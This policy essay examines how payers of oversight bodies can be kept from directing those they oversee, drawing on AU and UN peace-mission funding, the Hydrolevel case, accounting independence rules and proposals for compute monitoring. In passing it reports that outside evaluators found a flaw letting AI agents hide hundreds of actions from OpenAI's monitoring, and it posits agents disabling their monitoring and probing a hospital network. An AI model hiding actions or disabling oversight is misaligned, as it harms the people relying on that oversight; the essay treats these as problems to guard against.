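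The countries with troops in AUSSOM asked for another 18 to 24 months of support. The US refused in September and offered 12 months to wind UNSOS down. In November, after reviewing the security risks, it decided instead to "support a one-year renewal of the mandates" of both UNSOS and AUSSOM, allAfrica's *U.S. Backs One-Year Renewal of UN, AU Security Missions in Somalia* (2026) reports. By early December, the AU's Peace and Security Council had endorsed the first two phases of a withdrawal, which run until December 2027, according to Mereja's *UN Security Council renews al-Shabaab sanctions on Somalia*.

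For more than four months, the AU had to plan for losing its supplies at the end of December. The US may have been right that Somalia relied too heavily on foreign troops, but a mission can hardly plan a careful handover when its largest supporter keeps changing the date. A funder with no command over a mission can still seriously damage it by being unpredictable. An AI auditor would have the same problem if a funder cancelled next year's grant in July and restored it in November, because some of its best staff might have left by then.

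The AU's plan for raising its own money includes a 0.2% levy on its members' imports. Capital FM's *AU Chief Pushes for African-Led Financing* reports that in July the head of the AU's Commission was still urging members to implement it.

### Resolution 2719: UN money under African command

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2719* (2023) offers AU missions a steadier source of money by allowing the Council to pay for them partly out of UN members' assessed contributions (their dues). A similar attempt in 2018 failed because of a threatened veto.

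The resolution comes with several conditions:

- The Security Council must authorise each mission and decide case by case whether it gets the money.
- UN dues can cover no more than 75% of a mission's annual budget.
- The AU keeps direct and effective command and control.
- The mission must follow the UN's financial rules and its standards for oversight and accountability.
- UN support must comply with the UN's human rights policy, which requires checks on the forces it helps.

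The US proposed the 75% limit in an amendment. According to Security Council Report's *February 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024), the African members had gone ahead with the vote without settling how to share the cost. Nine members supported the amendment and six abstained, including all three African members. France abstained because it wasn't clear who would pay the other 25%, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Opens Door to UN Funding for African-led Peace Missions* (2023). This objection was fair because a mission needs its full budget to operate.

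#### Can the payer's accounting rules coexist with the AU's command?

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Next Steps on the Financing of African Peace Support Operations* (2024) argues that the conditions on command and on financial rules are "incompatible". Under the UN's rules, the Secretary-General decides what goes into a peacekeeping budget, including its objectives, activities and resources, before the General Assembly votes on it. The Secretary-General also controls the spending and can delegate that authority only within the UN. The AU therefore doesn't fully command a mission if the Secretary-General sets its objectives and approves its spending.

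The Center describes two ways around this. Neither satisfies every condition in the resolution.

The UN could pay a subvention, a lump sum towards the mission's costs. The General Assembly would approve the amount, the Secretary-General would transfer it, and the head of the AU Commission would manage it. The AU would have real command, but the mission wouldn't go through the UN's normal budget process.

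Alternatively, the UN could use its normal process and keep some authority over what it funds. This would be simplest in a joint UN-AU mission, where the UN could account for the money in its usual way but the AU would have to share command.

An AI auditor with public funding would face the same choice. Suppose a ministry gives it $12 million. If the ministry must approve every objective and activity in advance, it can strike out a test that might embarrass a favoured company. If it pays a lump sum and sends an accountant at the end of the year, it can still check that the money was spent on audits. The second arrangement protects the auditor's independence better, but the ministry would discover waste later. Quarterly payments could limit the loss, provided the ministry could stop them only for financial misconduct and not because of a finding.

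A percentage limit can also be hard to apply, as Somalia shows. In 2022, the AU mission's own budget was about $188 million, while UNSOS received about $522 million. The resolution doesn't specify whether UNSOS's budget counts as part of the mission's cost. If all of it does, UN dues were already paying about 74% of the total, which would leave almost nothing for stipends under the 75% limit.

#### What has come of it

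AUSSOM was the obvious candidate to be the first mission to use Resolution 2719, but the US opposed this in December 2024, saying Somalia hadn't met the conditions for an immediate transition. Three years after the resolution passed, AUSSOM still relies on UNSOS and voluntary donations. In November 2026, the AU and the EU were again calling for predictable and sustainable funding, according to allAfrica's *AU, EU Warn Funding Shortfalls Could Undermine Somalia Security Gains* (2026).

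The resolution puts the African Union in command and divides the cost among all UN members, but the Security Council still decides whether to start paying, and the US can veto that decision.

### Consent and recall

All these missions depend on governments they can't command. When the MFO confirms a violation, the country responsible is supposed to correct it within 48 hours, but the MFO can't force it to. Its officers meet their Egyptian and Israeli counterparts every day, according to the MFO's *Our Mission*, and much of its work is talking. The MFO's record is therefore evidence about how to protect an inspector from its payers, but not about what would happen if those payers could order the inspected party to act, as they might in AI.

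A host country can also withdraw its consent, as Egypt did in May 1967 when it told an earlier UN force to leave Sinai. The UN withdrew the force, and war broke out within three weeks. The 1979 treaty and the MFO's Protocol formally prohibit Egypt and Israel from removing the MFO without each other's agreement. An AI developer could similarly sign a contract that lets it end an auditor's access only if a regulator or a rival company agrees.

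Somalia's government kept more control over the missions it hosted. It expelled senior UN and AU officials, accusing them of misconduct and interference. It also interfered in the missions' planning and deployments, which made their work harder. A developer that can remove an auditor's staff has a similar power, no matter who pays them.

States can recall their soldiers too, as Burundi threatened to do. This is less of a risk for an auditor that employs its own people, since no government can order METR's staff home. But auditors may also borrow engineers or computing power, and the lender could ask for them back during an awkward audit.

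The MFO's rules offer some protection against this. Countries agree not to withdraw their contingents without adequate notice to the Director-General. If a withdrawal leaves troops from fewer than four countries besides the US, American law requires the US to make every possible effort to find a replacement promptly. An AI auditor could ask the organizations that lend it staff to give a year's notice before withdrawing them, and ask a government to promise substitutes if they do.

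## Should a payer be barred from directing the developer under audit?

Egypt, Israel and the United States pay for the observers in Sinai but can't tell them what to report. Someone paying for an AI audit could accept the same limit and still want to give the developer orders, such as delaying a model or stopping a training run. A rival shouldn't get that power by helping to pay for an audit. But a regulator may well need it, and a rule against orders from any payer would force the regulator to choose between funding inspections and acting on their findings.

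### Three possible rules

A ban could take three forms:

1. The auditor rule: once the work has begun, a payer may not tell the auditor whom to assign, what to examine or what to report.
2. The leverage rule: a payer may not use the audit to make the developer do something. This covers the findings, anything else the payer learns from the audit, and the threat to stop paying for it.
3. The total bar: a payer may not direct the developer in any capacity, even through a power that has nothing to do with the audit.

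Suppose a cloud company called Tarnside rents computing power to Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, and also pays for Larkfield's audit. If Tarnside tells the auditor to stay out of its data centres, it breaks the auditor rule. If it learns of an embarrassing finding and offers to keep quiet in return for a longer contract, it breaks the leverage rule. If it switches off Larkfield's chips over an unpaid bill, it breaks only the total bar.

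Directing a developer means giving it an instruction backed by something it stands to lose. A foundation that publishes an article urging Larkfield to delay a model hasn't directed the company, because Larkfield can ignore the article without losing anything. All three rules would let payers argue in public.

### Testing the rules on six payers

| Payer | Auditor rule | Leverage rule | Total bar |
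|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Works, and matters most here | Adds little | Makes no sense, since a company has to run itself |
| A rival | Works | Works, and matters most here | Costs little, unless the rival is also an investor or supplier |
| An investor or cloud supplier | Works | Works, but breaches are hard to prove | Takes away votes and contract rights |
| A philanthropy | Works, if the grant sets the mandate beforehand | Works | Costs little |
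| The developer's own government | Works, if a law sets the mandate | Needs an exception for lawful orders | Fails when the government is also the regulator |
| A foreign government | Works | Needs the same exception, within its own territory | Fails when that government regulates the developer's sales |

The auditor rule would let a developer that pays for its own audit correct errors and protect trade secrets, but not approve the conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR passes this test because Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes and can demand cuts only in narrow categories that it set out beforehand, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it, according to The Indian Express. If that includes Faculty, whose work Anthropic pays for, the arrangement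 with Faculty fails the test.

The auditor rule also needs to cover people who supply something other than money, because a rule about fees wouldn't have applied to METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR took no fee for the assessment, but that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

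A company that is only a rival has no legitimate orders to give the developer, so even the total bar would take away nothing it ought to have. But some rivals also own part of the developer and supply it with chips, as Google does with Anthropic. Under the total bar, such a company could lose its shareholder votes and its right to enforce its contracts if it paid for an audit. A company would not give up control over a $2 billion stake in order to contribute $2 million to an audit.

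The leverage rule lets investors and suppliers keep those rights, but it's harder to enforce. If Tarnside raises Larkfield's prices a week after a bad finding, it can say that electricity has become more expensive. A simple precaution is to give Tarnside the report only when the public gets it, so it can't exploit a finding before then. METR already restricts access to information in a similar way. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

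Philanthropies usually have no power over a developer, so they would lose little under the total bar, but they may still have ties to one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to the news agency AFP. METR says it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. The rules should also apply regardless of a payer's legal form. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but it controls OpenAI, so the rules should treat it as the developer if it pays for an audit of OpenAI.

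A total bar on payers directing the developer fails most clearly when a government pays. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can appoint experts at public expense, read their findings, and then restrict or recall the model. Under a total bar, the Commission would have to either stop paying the experts or give up its power to restrict or recall the model. If it stopped paying them, someone else would have to, most likely the developers.

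The same example shows that the total bar can't cover every foreign government either. The Commission is foreign to OpenAI, but it can lawfully decide which models OpenAI sells in Europe. A foreign government with no such legal role should have no more say over OpenAI than a rival does.

An exception for governments has to be narrow, because governments are also developers' customers. Suppose a defence ministry pays for Larkfield's audit, learns that a safeguard makes the model refuse military tasks, and hints that Larkfield will lose a contract unless it removes the safeguard. The ministry would be using the audit as leverage, without any statutory power to demand the change. The exception should cover only orders made under a published legal power, with written reasons and a right of appeal.

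So the total bar does little harm when the payer has no legitimate power over the developer, but in those cases the leverage rule already forbids most of what the payer could do. The bar's one advantage is that nobody has to prove the payer's motive, and that doesn't justify driving away investors or stopping regulators who pay for audits from directing developers.

### How a rival used a safety code

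The US Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) shows what a competitor can do from inside a safety body. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that writes safety codes, relying mostly on volunteers from industry and government. Its boiler code was nominally advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode.

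McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971, it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to Hydrolevel, a newer company whose device included a time delay.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped write a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer.

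ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply to his own question. He treated the reply as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME's letterhead.

The reply warned that, with a time delay, nobody could be sure that the water wouldn't fall to a dangerous level. An appeals court later pointed out that this was wrong, because a device mounted high enough would still cut off the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

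Hydrolevel complained in 1972. By then James chaired the subcommittee, and he reported its view of the complaint to the main committee. ASME conceded that the code didn't forbid time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested. After an article in the Wall Street Journal in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had behaved properly. It didn't discover that James had helped write the original letter. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee the next year. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

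The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability under competition law by six votes to three. The majority held that ASME was responsible for people who appeared to speak for it, even if they were really serving their own employers. If ASME had been liable only for conduct it had approved, it could have protected itself by not looking too closely. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought this was unfair to a nonprofit that answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had exposed it to triple damages, which he called "potentially crippling".

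#### What this means for the three rules

McDonnell & Miller contributed an employee's time instead of money, which makes it a payer in the broad sense. It got ASME to make a statement that drove customers away from Hydrolevel, but it never gave Hydrolevel an order. A ban on giving orders would not have covered this, and neither would the leverage rule as stated above. The leverage rule should therefore also forbid payers from using an audit to harm the developer's business.

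The auditor rule fits the case better, because the problem was that McDonnell & Miller influenced what the safety body reported. Something similar could happen in the pooled fund for AI audits. Suppose Ashdown, one of Larkfield's rivals, lends the fund an engineer. Larkfield uses an unusual safeguard, and the engineer helps write a letter asking whether safeguards of that type meet the fund's standard. If the engineer's friend then answers the letter alone, Ashdown's sales staff can show that answer to every customer in the industry.

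A few simple precautions would have made this much harder at ASME. Someone with no stake in the market could have checked the answer, the sender of the letter could have been required to name everyone who helped write it, and James could have stayed out of the complaint about his company's rival. ASME could have done all this without expelling everyone who worked in the industry. *Standards and anti competitive behavior the hydrolevel case* (2011), an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, argues that people with an interest in a standard can contribute valuably to it if the committee is balanced and they disclose their interests.

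Honest auditors shouldn't have much to fear from the ruling. The Supreme Court noted that nobody in the case challenged an interpretation made in good faith and reasonably supported by safety concerns. An auditor that gives Larkfield a low grade for good reasons is in a very different position from Hardin.

### The other arguments for a bar

Conflicts of interest also affect payers who aren't rivals. An investor that profits from an early release could fund an audit, push for easy tests, and then cite the results to press the developer to release sooner. Having everyone agree on the mandate before the work starts makes this harder, because the payer can't choose the tests after seeing how the model performs. But a mandate that can't change would stop the auditor from following up on surprises. The auditor should therefore be able to change the tests without the payer's permission, and the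 payer shouldn't be able to change them.

A second worry is that the payer could gain access to the developer's secrets. To stop embedded evaluators from leaking information to rivals, the two sides have discussed having the developer's employees watch them at work, according to The Indian Express. A payer that could read everything the auditor reads would be more dangerous, especially if it could also tell the developer to abandon a promising method. Redaction can't fully solve this, because the information that shows how risky a model is would often help a competitor too. It's better to limit who sees the full report. Brundage and colleagues would give it to the developer's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else, which can include payers, gets a summary or a redacted version.

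The last argument is about unaccountable power. A foundation that could halt a training run would have authority over a technology used by hundreds of millions of people, but voters couldn't remove the foundation and courts might be unable to review its decisions. AFP reports that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Microsoft would be subject to that oversight, so he has an interest in limiting it, but he's right about the danger.

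Orders based on AI tests also need careful judgement because the tests are still crude. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it's very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the tests are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A payer with the power to give orders could stop a harmless product or insist on releasing a dangerous one because of a misleading test result.

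Reserving orders for a lawful authority addresses this concern, since such an authority has to give reasons and a court can overrule it. But that authority may not exist, as in Illinois. If Larkfield were about to release something dangerous, an investor's threat to pull its money might be the only thing that could stop the release, and the leverage rule would forbid that threat if it relied on the audit. This is a real drawback, but an investor with that power could also use it to speed up a release, and investors usually have more to gain from speed.

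### What would a bar cost?

Payers can reasonably expect to know that the auditor isn't wasting their money. If a foundation gives an auditor $12 million and gets a sloppy report, it should be able to stop paying. The risk is that the foundation will call a report sloppy because it dislikes the findings, so someone else should judge the quality of the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent analysis of how good audits and auditors are, and publish the results. A foundation could then withdraw its money if the auditor failed an outside review, but not because it disliked a conclusion.

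A stronger objection is that developers may ignore findings if nobody can make them act. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI in July and August 2026 gives some evidence. Each sent one researcher, and the two found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though nobody had ordered it to. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

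OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't say independently whether OpenAI had redacted anything. OpenAI had good reason to fix these flaws because they could have hurt OpenAI itself. The case therefore doesn't show that a developer would fix a problem if doing so meant delaying a profitable model.

A contract could close much of the gap, without giving payers any power over the developer, by requiring the developer to answer each serious finding in writing and let the auditor test the fix. If OpenAI had agreed to this, METR and Redwood could have checked whether an agent could still hide its actions. The developer could reject a recommendation, but it would have to record its reasons.

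A bar may also discourage people from paying. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their joint effort, and companies rarely spend that much without wanting some say in what happens. Under the leverage rule, the payers most likely to leave are those that hoped to use the audit to get something from the developer, and the fund can do without them. The total bar would also deter an investor who only wanted to keep an ordinary shareholder vote.

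### Limits that the law already sets

Two areas of law already separate some of these roles. One covers auditors of company accounts, and the other covers outsiders who run a company without sitting on its board.

#### Auditors may not manage their clients

The SEC's *§ 210.2–01* (2021) sets out when the US markets regulator considers an accountant independent of a client. It asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the accountant could be impartial. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship does any of four things:

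- It gives the accountant and the client a shared or conflicting interest.
- It makes the accountant audit its own work.
- It makes the accountant act as the client's management or employee.
- It makes the accountant an advocate for the client.

An accountant loses its independence if it serves as a director, officer or employee of a client, even temporarily, or performs "any decision-making, supervisory, or ongoing monitoring function" for the client. This rule keeps auditors from judging their own decisions. If an AI auditor had decided that Larkfield should release a model, for example, it would have a reason to conclude in a later audit that the release had gone well.

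The words "ongoing monitoring" would cause trouble if lawmakers copied them into a rule for AI. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include continuous automated monitoring, because an AI system can change within days of a report. Monitoring a developer so that outsiders can trust it is different from doing the monitoring that the developer ought to do itself. Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks like the second kind, since Mother Jones quotes Goodfire's plan to use its platform to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment". Goodfire could do this useful work under a rule like the SEC's, but it would then be hard to call Goodfire an independent auditor of the same training runs.

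Under the SEC rule, an accountant is also not independent if the client has invested in it or agreed to do so. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, as it reportedly considered doing, Goodfire would have failed that test too.

Accountants outside the US have similar limits. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code, used in many countries, that forbids a firm to take on management responsibilities for an audit client. IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025) also lists separate sections on serving as a director or officer of an "assurance client", on taking a job with one, and on staff who have worked with one for a long time. Those sections are a closer model for AI audits because assurance work includes checking claims other than accounts.

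None of these rules restrains a payer who isn't the auditor. A rival could fund Larkfield's audit and also give Larkfield orders without breaking them, as long as the auditor stayed out of Larkfield's decisions.

#### A funder that runs the board

Company law restrains some funders. Part 10 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as someone whose instructions the company's directors are "accustomed" to following. If Tarnside told a British developer's board every month which models to release, and the board always obeyed, Tarnside would probably be a shadow director.

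*Duties owed by shadow directors* (Witney, 2016) explains that it's hard to become a shadow director by accident. The directors must regularly obey the outsider, so a single instruction isn't enough. The outsider must also control the whole board or at least a "governing majority" of it. Courts have allowed lenders to attach conditions to their support when the company remained free to refuse the money. Tarnside could therefore offer to fund an audit on condition that Larkfield tests its safeguards first, as long as Larkfield could refuse the offer.

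A shadow director takes on duties to the company. In 2013, an English judge held that these duties apply at least to the instructions the shadow director gives, and normally include a duty of good faith. A rival that became a shadow director would therefore normally have to act in good faith towards the company it was trying to beat.

The law on shadow directors can't replace the leverage rule. A single order to delay a model could cost Larkfield a lot of money, but it wouldn't make the board "accustomed" to obeying. The law is also British, while most leading developers are American.

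Its exceptions are a useful model, though. A person doesn't become a shadow director just because the board follows their professional advice or follows instructions they give under a statutory power. An auditor can therefore recommend a delay, and a regulator can order one. Witney's criticism of a 2015 reform is a reason to draft any new rule carefully. He argues that the reform left the law unclear and may have unwanted effects, as lenders and large shareholders reconsider whether they could become liable.

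### A sample clause

A contract between a payer, an auditor and a developer could separate payment, audit and orders like this:

1. Payment. The payer shall pay the agreed amounts on the agreed dates. It may withhold money only if an independent reviewer finds that the auditor has misspent it or has done work below the agreed standard. It may not withhold money because of a finding.
2. Audit. Within the agreed mandate, the auditor alone decides whom to assign, what to examine, how to examine it and what to report. The developer may correct factual errors and redact information in the categories listed in the contract. The auditor may say publicly how redactions affect its conclusions.
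3. Information. The payer receives the report when the public does, and receives no other confidential information from the audit.
4. Orders. Neither the payer nor the auditor may direct the developer. The payer may not use the audit to obtain an advantage from the developer or to harm its business. This doesn't limit orders that a public authority gives under a statute, or votes and contract rights that the payer exercises without using confidential information from the audit.
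5. Response. The developer shall answer each serious finding in writing within ten working days. The auditor may test any repair.
6. Urgent danger. If the auditor reasonably believes that serious harm could occur before the developer's normal response is due, it shall immediately tell a named executive, the board's safety committee and any public authority with power to act. The developer shall pause the activity for 24 hours, unless the executive gives written reasons to continue. If the danger remains after 72 hours, the auditor may publish a warning that leaves out details useful to attackers.

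A regulator that funds an audit is both a payer and a public authority. Under items 3 and 6, its funding office would wait for the published report, while its enforcement office would hear about an urgent danger at once.

#### Testing the clause

Suppose the government and Larkfield's three rivals pay for the audit. Late on a Friday night, the auditor finds that AI agents in a training run have disabled part of their monitoring and are probing a hospital's computer network.

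The auditor calls the named executive, the safety committee and the regulator. Larkfield pauses the run. The rivals hear nothing, so they can't phone Larkfield's customers on Saturday morning. By Sunday, Larkfield's engineers have restored the monitoring, and the auditor checks that the agents can no longer disable it.

The accounting rules forbid an auditor from acting as a manager. The automatic pause is consistent with this because the auditor only raises an alarm, and Larkfield still makes the decision. The company agreed to the pause in advance as part of its own safety policy, and its executive can cancel it by giving a reason.

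False alarms have a price. If a pause costs c, a proportion p of alarms are genuine, and pausing after a genuine alarm prevents harm worth H, then pausing is worthwhile on average when:

p × H > c

If a day's pause costs $2 million and only one alarm in twenty is genuine, pausing for a genuine alarm would have to prevent more than $40 million of harm to be worthwhile. An attack on a hospital could easily do more harm than that, but a model that sometimes gives rude answers wouldn't, so the clause is right to limit the pause to serious harm.

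Now suppose the executive refuses to pause because the run is behind schedule. The clause lets the auditor publish a warning after 72 hours, but the agents could be inside the hospital's network within minutes. The clause therefore also needs to let the auditor immediately warn anyone directly in danger. The hospital could then disconnect its systems even if Larkfield did nothing.

A regulator with the legal power to stop the run can now use it. If no authority has that power, the auditor can warn people but can't make Larkfield stop. Giving the power to the payers would put it in the hands of three companies that profit when Larkfield loses time, and they might claim urgent danger too often. A legislature would do better to give it to a public authority before an auditor has to give such a warning.

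## Who should hold the controls when computing power is overseen?

Compute oversight is harder to divide among separate parties than an audit because the system that measures how a developer uses its chips may also be able to limit that use. Larkfield, the invented AI developer from earlier sections, can ignore an auditor's report, but not a system that switches off its chips. Whoever runs the monitoring may therefore be able to direct what the developer does.

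Under some schemes, Larkfield's chips would work only while somebody kept renewing a permission or sending inspectors. Whoever did this could stop the company by doing nothing, without ordering a stop. For each form of compute oversight, it therefore matters who pays, who runs it, who can order a stop, and what happens if nobody acts.

### Reports from cloud companies

Developers often rent their chips from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies check who their largest customers are, keep records of what those customers do, and report to the government when the law requires it. In some cases, cloud companies would also enforce the rules by cutting off a customer's access to chips. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board.

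Cloud companies collect much of the necessary data for billing, so reporting it might not cost them much, and they could pass the cost on to customers. They can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or just running one, and how much computation the customer uses. But they can't currently tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test without seeing its code and data. A cloud company's report could show that Larkfield had trained a model above a legal size limit, but not that the model was dangerous.

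President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

#### When the cloud company has a stake in the developer

Some developers run their own data centres, and others have close ties to the company that supplies their chips. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited Microsoft's ties with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties in all these cases, so that a developer couldn't escape them by calling its computing "internal".

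That would bring every large developer under the rules, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose Tarnside, the cloud company from the previous section, earns $3 billion a year from Larkfield and owns a tenth of it. If Tarnside reports an illegal training run, it may lose some of that income, and its shares in Larkfield may fall. Tarnside also rents chips to Larkfield's rival Ashdown. Tarnside can tell from its own records roughly how much computation Ashdown is putting into its next model, and if it had the power to enforce the rules, it could cut Ashdown off on mere suspicion. Tarnside therefore has a reason to be too lenient with Larkfield and too harsh with Ashdown.

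Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect on competition, because the rules would cover only workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. I doubt this helps much, since customers with workloads of that size are the ones cloud companies invest in and compete with. Competition authorities in the US and the UK were already looking into these relationships when the paper came out.

A law could reduce the conflict by leaving Tarnside as little discretion as possible. It could specify what Tarnside must report, have the report go to the regulator automatically, and let the regulator compare it with chip makers' sales records. Tarnside could still cut off customers for not paying their bills, but it would need a written order from the regulator to cut them off for breaking AI rules.

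### Inspectors in data centres

Inspectors can check a data centre's chip and power records, and can have the operator rerun a job to confirm that it was described accurately. They could work for a government or for a treaty body, as nuclear inspectors do for the IAEA. If they only report what they find, they have no more power over a developer than an auditor has.

Inspectors gain much more power if the developer can't work without them. American meat producers, for example, can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. That's a sensible rule for meat, but it means a government could close a slaughterhouse by failing to pay for an inspector. A data centre could have the same problem. To avoid it, the law could let work continue under cameras if an inspector failed to turn up, and treat a developer's refusal to let one in as a violation. Some training would then run for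 a few days without an inspector in the building.

The slaughterhouse example comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. Under their draft treaty, many training runs could not begin until inspectors approved them in writing, so an inspector could block a run by not signing.

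### Rules built into chips

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. The second processor could confirm, for instance, that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. This could be useful between rival countries because, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, there may be no organisation they would all trust to inspect their AI programmes closely.

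The same device could also enforce rules, such as by blocking the training of models above a certain size. The manufacturer could give the power to change those rules to the chip's owner, a group of governments, or anyone in between. The device could block the chip unless it received an update about every three months. A choice made in the factory about who may sign these updates could therefore determine who can direct Larkfield years later.

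Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare several versions:

- **Measurement only.** The developer can prove that it followed the rules or refuse to, and governments decide how to respond. The chip itself doesn't restrict anyone.
- **Built-in rules.** The chip refuses forbidden work, and governments must agree before the rules can change.
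- **Operating licences.** The chip works only with a current permission, perhaps signed by the government of the country it's in. This gives that government a lot of power over individual users.

Buyers would presumably pay for the extra hardware. An international body would also have to monitor the factories and keep a register of chips, but Aarne and Petrie don't specify how it would be funded.

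They think that an agreement based on measurement would probably be more stable than one based on built-in rules, and they support this with a model of a race between two countries. The value of staying in the agreement is 1. W is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first country to break the agreement wins. Breaking it is worthwhile if:

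W × (1 − p) × q > 1

If W is 1.5 and p is 10%, the first country to break the agreement needs more than a 74% chance of winning. If W is 2, it needs only 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much countries want to win. The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which understates the temptation to break the agreement.

Measurement alone should keep q fairly low, because the other country can respond as soon as it detects a violation. With built-in rules, by contrast, a country that escaped them would be racing against a rival whose chips were still restricted. But an agreement based on measurement could collapse suddenly, since everyone's chips could be used for forbidden work as soon as the agreement ended.

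### Money and votes in proposed agreements

No such agreement exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and notes that they depend on technology that isn't yet reliable enough.

The MIRI draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Illinois audit law, and require approval for those above 10²². It is unusually specific about money and votes. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring under an Executive Council, which at first would have only two members, the US and China. Council members would pay the whole regular budget and decide how to divide it.

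| Decision | Who makes it | If the US and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run that needs approval | Inspectors representing both countries | The run doesn't start |
| Pause a run that has started | The technical body, but either country can veto | The run continues |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | The council | There is no inspection |
| Disable chips remotely, once that is possible | The council | The chips stay on |
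| Appoint or recall the technical body's head | The council | Nothing changes |
| Adopt a new budget | The council | There is no new budget |

Either country can stop a training run before it starts by withholding its signature, but once the run is under way, either can veto a pause. The US could therefore block a pause in an American run even if the technical body had found something alarming, though China could respond by refusing to approve the next one.

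The US and China would pay for the monitoring, choose its head and control the stop orders. Scher and colleagues chose this design because no agreement would work without both countries, and neither is likely to trust a monitor that the other could control. Their rivalry would give some protection against lenient inspections, as the rivalry between Egypt and Israel does in Sinai. But the two could agree to relax the limits, and no other country would have a vote. The article on the budget has no penalty for a member that doesn't pay, so if the two split the cost equally, either could withhold half the money.

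Later proposals add little about funding. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers the technical side of verification but not the institutions that would enforce an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the MIRI draft but focuses on verifying limits on research. It suggests that representatives of some member countries could staff the verification body, which might leave inspectors also answering to their own governments, as UNSCOM's did. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests combining monitoring chips with inspections like the IAEA's, and warns that industry could capture the body in charge.

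*Who Can Say No?* (2026) has a much clearer funding plan, though for a body that would judge companies' answers about who controls their AI, not monitor chips or have any power to stop a developer. AI laboratories and large investors would pay a levy into a pooled account that others managed. The body would need two years of funding in place before it published its first judgement, and that would protect its early judgements well. But only participating companies would pay, and the body would dissolve if nobody had joined after two years.

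### A design with separate money, monitoring and orders

Suppose five countries set up an agency to monitor large data centres, with a budget of $200 million a year. Each country pays in proportion to its share of the members' AI chips, but no country pays more than 35% of the budget. If the cap leaves a shortfall, the other countries cover it, also in proportion to their chips.

| Country | Share of chips | Yearly dues | Votes on a stop order |
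|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 50% | $70 million | 1 |
| Belmar | 25% | $65 million | 1 |
| Castria | 10% | $26 million | 1 |
| Delmark | 10% | $26 million | 1 |
| Estow | 5% | $13 million | 1 |

The agency employs its own inspectors and sends their findings to all five governments at once. It can't switch off any chips. A stop order needs four of the five votes, and the government of the country where the chips are must then carry it out under its own law.

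Arden might well refuse to join on these terms, since it has half the chips but would have only one vote. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to push for a veto. If every country had one, the agency could still report violations, but any government could block a stop order against its own developers.

#### Arden stops paying

Suppose the agency reports a violation in Arden, and Arden withholds its $70 million. If the agency has a reserve of that size, it can work normally for a year. After that, the other four would have to raise their dues by 54% or accept cuts.

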